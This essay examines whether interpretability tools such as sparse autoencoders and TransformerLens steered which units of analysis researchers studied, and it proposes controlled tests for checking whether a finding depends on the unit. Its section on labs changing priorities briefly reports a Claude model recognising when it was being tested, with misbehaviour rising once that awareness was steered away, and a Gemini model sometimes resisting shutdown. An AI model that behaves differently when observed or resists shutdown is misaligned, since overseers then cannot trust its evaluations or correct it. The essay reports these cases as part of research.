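The weak claim is that tools make some questions easier to study than others, and researchers ask the easier ones more often. The strong claim is that the field held certain hypotheses because of its tools, not because of evidence about the networks. If the strong claim is true, researchers with different tools would have reached different conclusions about the same networks.

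If the weak claim is true, studies should cluster on the units and models that software makes easy to access, and should shift when the software changes. The claim would be false if researchers chose hard-to-access units just as often.

A tool that came before a hypothesis didn't necessarily steer researchers toward it. Galileo needed a telescope to see Jupiter's moons, but the moons were already there. Better evidence of steering would be that researchers changed their beliefs when they switched tools but kept the same network, or that they held on to a belief after their own tests had gone against it. The claim would lose support if researchers had stated the hypothesis before the tool existed, dropped units that their tools favoured, or reached the same conclusion using tools with different assumptions.

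One small case meets the first of these standards. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello and probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, so the team concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. As Mueller and colleagues recount, Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model instead represents pieces as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", with the perspective changing every turn. Linear probes worked with those labels. The original choice of labels had led to the wrong conclusion, which other researchers corrected within about five months. For the strong claim to hold for the whole field, such an error would have to spread further and last longer.

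### How a tool can influence what people study

Software makes some parts of a model easier to reach than others. Dumas's library nnterp covers layers and blocks in more than 50 model variants. Attention weights take more effort because users have to switch to a slower way of computing attention, and support was unfinished for several model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Neurons, queries, keys, values and the router scores of mixture-of-experts models were left for future work. Someone comparing gpt-oss with Llama could therefore read out a layer in both with one line of code, but had to write and check their own code to compare heads or neurons.

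Libraries also affect which models people study. Dumas says TransformerLens needs a hand-written adaptation for each new architecture, which favours models that somebody has already adapted. Researchers used one of these, GPT-2 small, for the indirect-object circuit, the dispute over subspace patching and many SAE experiments. Nanda, who co-wrote TransformerLens, and his team at Google DeepMind no longer recommend GPT-2 small as a default for open-ended exploration. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) warn that people who study such small models may be investigating quirks that don't carry over to current ones.

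Published dictionaries have a similar effect, because training an SAE takes far more computing power than using one. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and Neuronpedia put their entries online with labels. Much of the later testing of SAEs used those models, including the main study of feature absorption, AxBench and the comparison of probes on 113 datasets, so critics of SAEs relied on the same public resources as supporters. AxBench also took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, which meant that every other method was tested on concepts from an SAE dictionary.

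Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to try simple methods first, but add that what counts as simple depends on what is already available. They say someone who has trained transcoders should treat circuit tracing as a standard tool. The same applies to newer units. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their J++ lenses with code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, so researchers can now read an activation as vocabulary tokens about as easily as they can look up a dictionary feature.

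Automated labels influence which units people read about. For example, Arora and colleagues' account of the Dallas question covers only neurons with meaningful descriptions. An equally important neuron with a poor description is likely to be left out of such an account, so readers will see a circuit made of parts that a labelling model could describe.

A standard way of reporting scores can also affect what people believe about a unit. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a language model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq suspected that many people outside interpretability didn't know this, partly because nearly all papers reported the loss on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same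 as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse.

Newcomers learn these habits from courses and guides. ARENA, a course by Callum McDougall, teaches interpretability with TransformerLens and has exercises on induction heads and the indirect-object circuit. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides often start their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Newcomers who rely on these guides miss studies of single neurons in language models from 2017 onwards and sparse codes for word vectors from 2018. They may then assume that the units in their first exercises are the obvious ones to start with.

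All this makes the weak claim plausible, but it shows only that tools could have influenced research. It doesn't establish how much they did. Download figures for TransformerLens or visitor numbers for Neuronpedia could show that many people use these tools, but not that those people would otherwise have studied a different unit.

Researchers can come to accept a hypothesis because their tools make it easy to study, if nobody compares the tools' unit of analysis with others. Mueller and colleagues observe that most studies devise their own evaluation and generally compare a method only with similar methods that use the same unit. If researchers test a new kind of SAE only against older kinds, the best performer will always be an SAE, and they can't learn from the result whether they should have used an SAE at all. Direct comparisons across units therefore test the choice of unit more seriously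 than another improvement in SAE design does. Mueller and colleagues cite a few such comparisons from 2024 but say they are not standard.

### Did the tool or the hypothesis come first?

The table shows the order of events for six hypotheses. The date for each tool is its first relevant use, which sometimes came years before a convenient public version.

| Hypothesis | Tool | When people proposed it | Order |
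|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron can have several meanings | Optimised pictures of neurons, 2009; several distinct pictures for each neuron, 2017 | As a general idea, 1986; as "polysemantic neurons", March 2020 | Idea, tool, name |
| Attention heads track grammar | Attention maps, 2015; BertViz, 2019 | 2019 | Tool first |
| BERT's layers follow the classical language pipeline | Probes on network layers, 2016 | For older software, decades earlier; for BERT, 2019 | Pipeline, tool, claim about BERT |
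| Networks store concepts in superposition | SAEs for language models, from late 2022 | 2020; demonstrated in toy networks, September 2022 | Hypothesis first |
| Language models have a global workspace | Jacobian lens, July 2026 | For brains, 1988; for language models with this lens, July 2026 | Theory of the brain, then tool and claim together |
| Most neurons are readable | AI agents that run experiments on neurons, 2026 | For an image model, 2020; for language models, October 2026 | Hypothesis first for images, tool first for text |

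Neuron viewers existed before the word "polysemantic", but OpenAI released the best-known one, Microscope, a month after "Zoom In" introduced the term. "Zoom In" relied on older techniques, and its best-known example had already appeared in "Feature Visualization" in 2017.

As early as 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described distributed representations, in which each concept activates many units and each unit helps to represent many concepts. They considered this an advantage, because a network can apply what it learns about one concept to similar ones. Anyone who knew their work had reason to expect neurons with several meanings before seeing any. The viewers provided striking examples, but they also encouraged people to see such neurons as a problem, because a page about one neuron is hard to use if that neuron has no single meaning.

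The superposition hypothesis came before the tool. Researchers trained SAEs on language models to undo superposition, so the hypothesis can't have come from SAEs.

The mathematics behind SAEs is much older than SAEs themselves, so it might have steered the field toward the superposition hypothesis. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published an influential method for sparse coding of natural images in 1996. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued in 2016 that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "tie", is a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and they used sparse coding to recover those senses. In 2021, a year before Elhage and colleagues published their work on toy networks, Zeyu Yun and colleagues fitted a sparse dictionary to a transformer's activations. Elhage and colleagues related superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals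 from a small number of measurements. Researchers therefore had both the hypothesis and a way to act on it, and their familiarity with one may have made the other more attractive.

Tools can also strengthen a belief that they did not create. SAE dictionaries full of entries with a single meaning seemed to confirm that networks contain superposed concepts. This is weak evidence, because an SAE also finds such entries in a network with random weights. In such cases, people build a tool because they hold a hypothesis, and the tool then returns results of the expected form whether or not the hypothesis is true. This effect doesn't show up in a table of dates, because the hypothesis came before the tool.

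The same objection applies to the pipeline in BERT. The hypothesis came from decades of language software, not from the probes. But probing several properties layer by layer always yields some order, and researchers who already had one in mind could easily recognise it in the results.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues presented the lens and the global workspace claim in the same study, so we can learn very little from the dates about whether the lens led them to the claim. The important thing is how much of their evidence they obtained without the lens.

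### When researchers gave up a unit

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority, after spending years making SAE features easy to study. Such a change would be rare if tools controlled what researchers believed. It can be traced in the posts listed under Kramár, a member of the team, on the forum LessWrong. The earlier posts present two new SAE designs and offer early access to the dictionaries for Gemma 2, and a later one reports negative results and the change in priority in its title.

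Nanda and colleagues took up SAEs hoping for an interpretable description of any activation, which would have made most other work easier. In the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity", they learned little about whether that was possible. They improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but didn't know what a lower error meant for anything they wanted to do. A series of practical tasks changed their minds. They had expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't, and results on making models forget information were also poor.

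The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody has thought to look for. For instance, SAEs helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. But the team concluded that SAEs did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

This is good evidence against the strong claim, because the team had invested heavily in SAEs and changed course when its own tests went badly. It also supports a more limited claim, that tools can delay researchers in finding out they are wrong, even if they don't determine what researchers eventually believe. The decision came seventeen months after "Towards Monosemanticity", and for part of that time the researchers measured progress with the tool's own scores. Nanda and colleagues call this a significant tactical error and doubt that they could have reached their conclusion with any confidence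 from those scores.

In December 2025 the team went further and gave up near-complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests but had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple vector, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that the older, more ambitious programme could succeed with more time.

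The new approach has its own bias. One reader of the post objected that choosing projects for their expected usefulness steers people away from important scientific work, whose value is often impossible to predict. A unit that describes the network correctly but has no application yet would do badly on practical tasks. Cost also still influences the choice of method. When the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, it first read the model's written reasoning, partly because looking inside such a large model is expensive. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied, so the team never had to choose an internal unit.

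Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the old agenda as a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. One of Lindsey's first reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss trouble. Another is that real incidents of misbehaviour have created a demand within the company for explanations of what the model was "thinking" at the time.

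This is weaker evidence than DeepMind's change of course, because a team can stop decomposing models when a different job becomes urgent, even if it still believes the components are real. Work on dictionaries also continued at Anthropic. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson, in the company's fellowship programme, presented a new kind of SAE that works with averages over whole conversation turns.

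It is less clear whether tools steered the earlier move away from neurons. Researchers turned to dictionaries although they already had good neuron viewers, which suggests that their tools didn't determine which unit they studied. But Cammarata now argues that they left neurons because weak tools and older architectures had made them look tangled. If that is right, researchers did abandon the unit their tools displayed, but they reached a wrong conclusion because the tools displayed it poorly.

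### Other causes of the same changes

New architectures explain some changes in the unit of analysis better than new tools do. Researchers could not study transformer heads until transformers were introduced in 2017. The residual stream likewise became a natural object of study when the field adopted models in which every component adds its output to one running vector.

Researchers have also changed tools because networks grew too large for the existing ones. Mueller and colleagues describe how, in the 1990s, researchers extracted rules or decision trees from small networks, often after making them even smaller. Larger networks yielded more rules than anyone could read, and visualisation became popular in the 2000s. By the time of BERT and GPT-2, the old ways of going through neurons had long been impractical, and researchers who wanted to know why these models worked so well turned to probes.

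Research communities' habits can lead them to study different units in the same period. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, around 2020, most interpretability work on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision. Researchers who worked on text mainly used probes and attention maps, or studied the geometry of vectors and single neurons. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because image and language networks differed. Still, researchers could have probed image networks in the same way, and Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps.

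Influential laboratories also shape what the field studies. Anthropic's 2023 SAE results inspired what Saphra and Wiegreffe call "a flurry of followup work", and they cite eleven examples from the following year. One reader of DeepMind's 2025 post blamed the long dominance of this style of research on "genius worship" in the community. A striking result from a well-known laboratory might have led to a similar wave of papers with any unit of analysis, so the wave of SAE papers may not be due to the tool itself.

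Mechanistic interpretability grew in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, helped it grow by giving millions of dollars in grants. This rapid growth should increase the influence of tools, because most people in the field have recently learned it from the same few guides and libraries.

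Commercial interests are now also involved. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Like any company that has invested in a method, Goodfire therefore has a financial reason to want its method to work, which in this case means wanting neurons to be readable. This is a reason to want replications from outside the company, but it isn't evidence that the measurements are wrong.

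These causes are difficult to separate from the influence of tools because the same people are often behind both. Nanda and Joseph Bloom, who wrote TransformerLens, and David Bau, a co-author of NNsight, also co-wrote "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" with Sharkey and others, which sets out what the field should work on. A published set of SAEs is a tool, but it also reflects a laboratory's decision to use a lot of computing power on one unit of analysis.

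To estimate how much tools contributed, researchers would need a count of published studies by unit and year, along with the models and software each study used. They could then check, for instance, whether studies of heads in gpt-oss became more common after a library began to support them, while studies of its layers did not. Mueller and colleagues organise the literature by unit, but they discuss examples and don't give proportions. Without a count, nobody can say how much TransformerLens or Gemma Scope influenced the field, whether neurons ever dominated research on language models, or whether the return to neurons in 2026 involves more than a few teams.

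### Electrodes and the neuron doctrine

Neuroscience went through a similar change of unit over a longer period. In the 1950s, fine metal electrodes let researchers record from one cell at a time in an animal's brain. They moved a shape in front of the animal and listened for the cell to fire. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this method to find cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to bars at a particular angle. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which holds that what an animal perceives corresponds to the activity of a few highly selective cells, while most others stay silent.

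The doctrine fits the instrument closely. Recording one cell at a time encourages researchers to ask what that cell stands for, and researchers who search by listening to cells fire will tend to find ones that respond strongly to something simple. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists later turned to population coding, in which many cells carry information jointly. That shift alone does not show that new instruments for recording many cells at once brought about the new theory.

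The dates don't support such a simple account. Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that groups of cells, which he called cell assemblies, represent things together, long before anyone could record such a group. One of the best-known demonstrations of population coding also used the old method. In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded cells in the motor cortex of monkeys one at a time while the animals reached in different directions. Each cell fired most for one preferred direction, but also fired for many others. The researchers combined the separate recordings:

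P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here cᵢ is an arrow of length one in cell i's preferred direction, and wᵢ measures how far the cell's firing is above or below its usual level. The sum P, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction in which the monkey moved its arm. If one cell's preferred direction is right and another's is up, and their weights are 3 and 4, then P is (3, 4). It points about 53 degrees above the horizontal, which is neither cell's preferred direction.

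Georgopoulos and colleagues kept the same electrode and changed only the analysis, so the tool had not prevented them from thinking about populations. Newer instruments did make further questions possible, though. Researchers can't tell whether cells' activity rises and falls together from moment to moment if they record the cells on different days, and theories about how the state of a whole population changes during one movement depend on this. The history of neuroscience therefore supports the weak claim well but the strong claim only partly.

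Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a model at once, but nobody can look at all of them. The software that selects and displays activations therefore limits what researchers see.

Psychology offers a clearer case of researchers getting a theory from a tool. In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), Gerd Gigerenzer argued that scientists get ideas about what they study from their methods, and that a community accepts such ideas more readily when its members use the method themselves. By the mid-1950s, statistical tests had become the standard way to analyse psychological experiments, and psychologists began to propose that the mind works like a statistician. In 1954, Wilson Tanner and John Swets described detecting a faint signal as a decision between two hypotheses. In 1967, Harold Kelley suggested that people explain each other's behaviour with something like an analysis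 of variance, a test that psychologists routinely used.

Interpretability shows a similar resemblance between tool and theory. An SAE treats an activation as the sum of a few items from a long list, each with its own direction, and researchers came to describe a model's "true features" in much the same terms. But Gigerenzer's argument is about where ideas come from and why they spread, and an idea that comes from a tool can still be correct. Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets helped found, has done well in experiments ever since.

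In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely, a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found that some were necessary for only one game. These transistors take part in basic operations, such as adding numbers, that are not specific to any game, but by the usual logic of such experiments, one that only Donkey Kong needed would be a Donkey Kong transistor. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as the firing of a visual neuron varies with what an animal sees, although the transistors do not represent brightness.

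Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods find interesting structure in the data but don't reveal how the chip processes information. A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain or a trained network, because engineers designed it and its parts are far less adaptable. It is useful because researchers already know how it works. Korznikov and colleagues had the same advantage when they tested SAEs on artificial data.

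## How can a researcher test whether a finding depends on the unit?

Researchers who study language models can't check their findings against a known answer, as Jonas and Kording could, but they can repeat a measurement with a different unit and see whether the conclusion changes. Two proposals from 2026 help clarify what this comparison requires.

### Six questions to ask about a finding

The advice from Hu and colleagues to treat the unit, or "explanatory object", as a hypothesis is one of six principles they published in November 2026. The principles amount to these questions:

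| Principle | Question |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Would another way of measuring give a different result? |
| Object | Is this the right kind of unit for the behaviour? |
| Use | Does the model use the information, or can researchers merely read it? |
| Role | What operation does the unit perform? |
| Organisation | How do the operations of different units depend on each other? |
| Invariance | What stays the same with another random seed, task or model? |

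Hu and colleagues suggest testing the object by looking at neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron can check whether the other neurons still carry the same information without it. One who finds a pattern across many neurons can check whether a few of them are enough to explain the behaviour.

Use and role are separate because an ablation can show that a unit matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so the disrupted singing doesn't reveal the region's function. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to say in advance what operation a unit performs, and to predict which later quantities will change and which won't.

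The last principle affects the choice of what to study, because if individual units differ between seeds but their arrangement persists, the arrangement may be the better object. A single study doesn't have to answer all six questions. Hu and colleagues support the principles with published examples, but they give no rule for deciding between two units.

### What a measurement leaves open

Joshi and colleagues explain why such a decision may be impossible. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that researchers can't distinguish with the available measurements and interventions. Evidence can narrow the possibilities to one class without showing which hypothesis in it is correct.

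Suppose an analyst describes a sound inside a network with two numbers, 3 for speech and 1 for music. Another analyst uses their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. Both descriptions are complete, because (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. In general,

q(r(x)) = q(a(a⁻¹(r(x))))

Suppose r turns an activation x into coordinates, and q turns the coordinates back into an activation. Applying any reversible mixing a to the coordinates, then undoing it before applying q, gives the same reconstruction. Researchers therefore can't use the reconstruction error to tell whether the network has a separate unit for music. A sparsity penalty excludes some mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions may score about equally well.

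This makes a claim like "the model has a feature for music" ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues list four uses of "feature" in interpretability: a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry and a component of a circuit. Their own definition covers any subspace, whether or not a person can interpret it. In the example, the evidence supports the claim that the activation contains the level of music, but not that music has its own coordinate.

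How much the unit matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a description that keeps two groups separable by a straight boundary, while steering needs the right subspace and editing knowledge needs the individual elements. They also compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that readers could take about half to be stronger than the evidence allowed. The study was a pilot and relied on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

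### Testing a claim about landmarks

Suppose a dictionary feature is active on "Eiffel Tower", "Louvre" and "Notre-Dame", and a researcher claims that it detects a landmark's city. The test described here is an inference from the two proposals and published controls, and neither group sets it out in this form.

The researcher first lists rival explanations. A supposed Paris unit might instead respond to France, to a region of the map or to writing about tourism. Single neurons, directions from a probe, or groups of either might also carry the information. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model might combine each item with a role, an explanation that most tools don't list. A text about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum would activate both a Paris unit and a Rome unit, and something else would have to record which city belongs to which landmark.

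In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places from Llama-2's activations. In the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance. But a probe could also do fairly well on a model that represented only countries, by learning each country's average position. They therefore left out one country at a time during training. For places in the missing country, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe usually placed the country in the right direction but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence for a real map, and accepted that regions larger or smaller than countries could still explain it.

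They also found single neurons whose weights picked out location, although they expected superposition to make neurons "the wrong level of analysis". Two different units therefore supported a claim about location in the same model.

**All the units should come from the same layer and the same token**, such as the last token of the landmark's name. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating facts about the same subject, used layer 16 for facts about cities with every method it tested. To include neurons in the comparison, the researcher can train both the dictionary and the probe on the activations inside one MLP block, before the down projection. Neurons, dictionary features and probe directions then describe the same vector.

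A researcher should compare equal numbers of each type of unit, such as one neuron with one dictionary feature and one direction, or ten of each, all chosen with the same labelled examples. Even this is only roughly fair, because a larger dictionary can split one feature into several. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Plotting scores for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units is more informative than making one comparison. In interventions, the researcher should also change the activation by the same amount for each type of unit.

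**Add controls.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It recommends comparing a result with random rotations of the activations, shuffled labels, partly trained models and networks with random weights. If B controls go through the same analysis, the chance of a score this high without a real effect is estimated as

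p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + B)

If none of 20 controls scores as high as the unit, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Each control must repeat the search that found the unit. A researcher who chose the best of 16,384 dictionary features should compare it with the best of 16,384 random directions, not with a single one. The test should also use landmarks that weren't used to choose the unit, so that a unit for the word "Eiffel" can't pass.

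The researcher then repeats the measurement with new landmarks, new sentences and a dictionary trained from another seed. Labels need to be checked again in the same way. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measured how well automated scores for dictionary features agreed when one part of the procedure changed. When the collection of text changed, agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the type of score, where 1 is perfect agreement. Together, such choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did.

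A researcher can intervene on the model to test predictions on which the rival accounts disagree. For a landmark in Lyon, a Paris unit should be inactive, and activating it should make the model answer "Paris". A unit for France should already be active, and increasing its activation should not change the answer. If the model uses a map of coordinates, setting them halfway between Paris and Lyon should make it answer with a town in between. To test the role account, the researcher can use a text with two landmarks and try to swap their cities without changing which cities the text involves.

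The intervention should also leave other facts unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs that includes a version of *RAVEL*, gives the example of making a model say that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The final score averages how well the intervention changes the chosen fact (cause) and how well it preserves the others (isolation). Both scores are worth reporting because an intervention that does nothing (cause 0, isolation 1) and one that replaces everything (cause 1, isolation roughly 0) both average about 0.5. Perfect isolation may be unrealistic, because *RAVEL* found that some related attributes, such as a country and its language, are highly entangled in the model.

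### A group of neurons that passed most of the tests

The closest published example shows why random controls aren't enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two possible answers. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced this preference on reworded questions and on ten new ones.

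Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The neurons activated almost identically on every question. The model relied on them, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular capital. A researcher who had stopped after the random control could easily have called them a circuit for capitals.

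For the landmark claim, the main possible results would support these conclusions:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| One kind of unit beats the controls and its rivals, and its prediction comes true | The finding depends on the unit, and the evidence favours that unit among those tested |
| Several kinds of unit do equally well | The finding doesn't depend on the choice among them |
| A unit predicts the city, but changing it has no effect | The information is readable there, but nothing shows that the model uses it |
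| An untrained network does equally well | The score doesn't reflect anything the model learned |
| The unit appears with only one seed | The single unit is unreliable, though a larger subspace may recur |
| Setting the unit to zero matters, but values from other landmarks work equally well | The model needs the unit for something other than the city |
| The unit is equally active for Paris and Lyon | It may represent France, but it doesn't identify the city |

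### What the test can't settle

Even if a unit passes every test, other units may pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small networks trained on simple logical tasks and found many circuits that performed the task perfectly, as well as several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

Yavuz found something similar in three larger models. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, but copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character could change a model's answer to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Copying the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident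 in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less confident" after seeing some of the data.

Two different units may therefore both be adequate. In Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class of explanations in such cases instead of picking one.

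Different circuits aren't always interchangeable, however. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Fewer than half produced a usable circuit. Mahale turned each usable circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves, and 73% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The circuits also showed almost no functional agreement beyond chance.

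Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, about 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, but it shows that trying a single setting for each kind of unit isn't enough, because a researcher could mistake the effect of a setting for an effect of the unit.

Researchers can't test every possible unit, though. Testing every subset of 12 neurons takes 4,096 runs, and 18 neurons would take 262,144. Hu and colleagues say that testing the object need not mean searching every level. But any comparison covers only the units researchers thought to include, and the right one may not be among them.

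Rotating activations or shuffling labels takes little compute, even for large models, while training several dictionaries takes a lot and training several language models is usually impractical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, which seems sensible. A researcher looking for ideas needs these checks only before presenting an idea as a finding.

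### What tools could display

Tools could make some of these checks routine. Apart from those credited to a source, the suggestions here are inferences from the evidence.

A visualization tool could show the same activation in two bases, with the most active neurons next to the most active dictionary features. In the two-neuron example, a user who saw both would notice the dog that the three-entry dictionary left out. The reconstruction error is zero, so it wouldn't reveal the omission.

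Other omissions do raise the reconstruction error, so each feature page could show that error for the displayed text. An average over a large collection can hide a poor reconstruction of one passage.

Examples should cover weak as well as strong activations. The viewer could also show how much each range of activation strengths affects the model's output, which would help users judge whether they can ignore weak activations, as Goodfire's researchers largely do.

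Researchers could report a label's score as a range across several collections of text and labelling models, next to the score of a random control. Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random dictionaries as a reusable baseline for this purpose. Researchers who train a dictionary several times could publish how often each feature recurs across the runs. For interventions, Yavuz recommends reporting a control that uses activations from comparable inputs, the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer, and how strongly the model preferred its original answer.

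Showing users a second basis could give them false confidence if they assume there are no others. The makers of a tool could measure how its display influences users by randomly giving some the neuron view and others the dictionary view of the same activations. If the two groups reached different conclusions about the network, the difference would come from the display.
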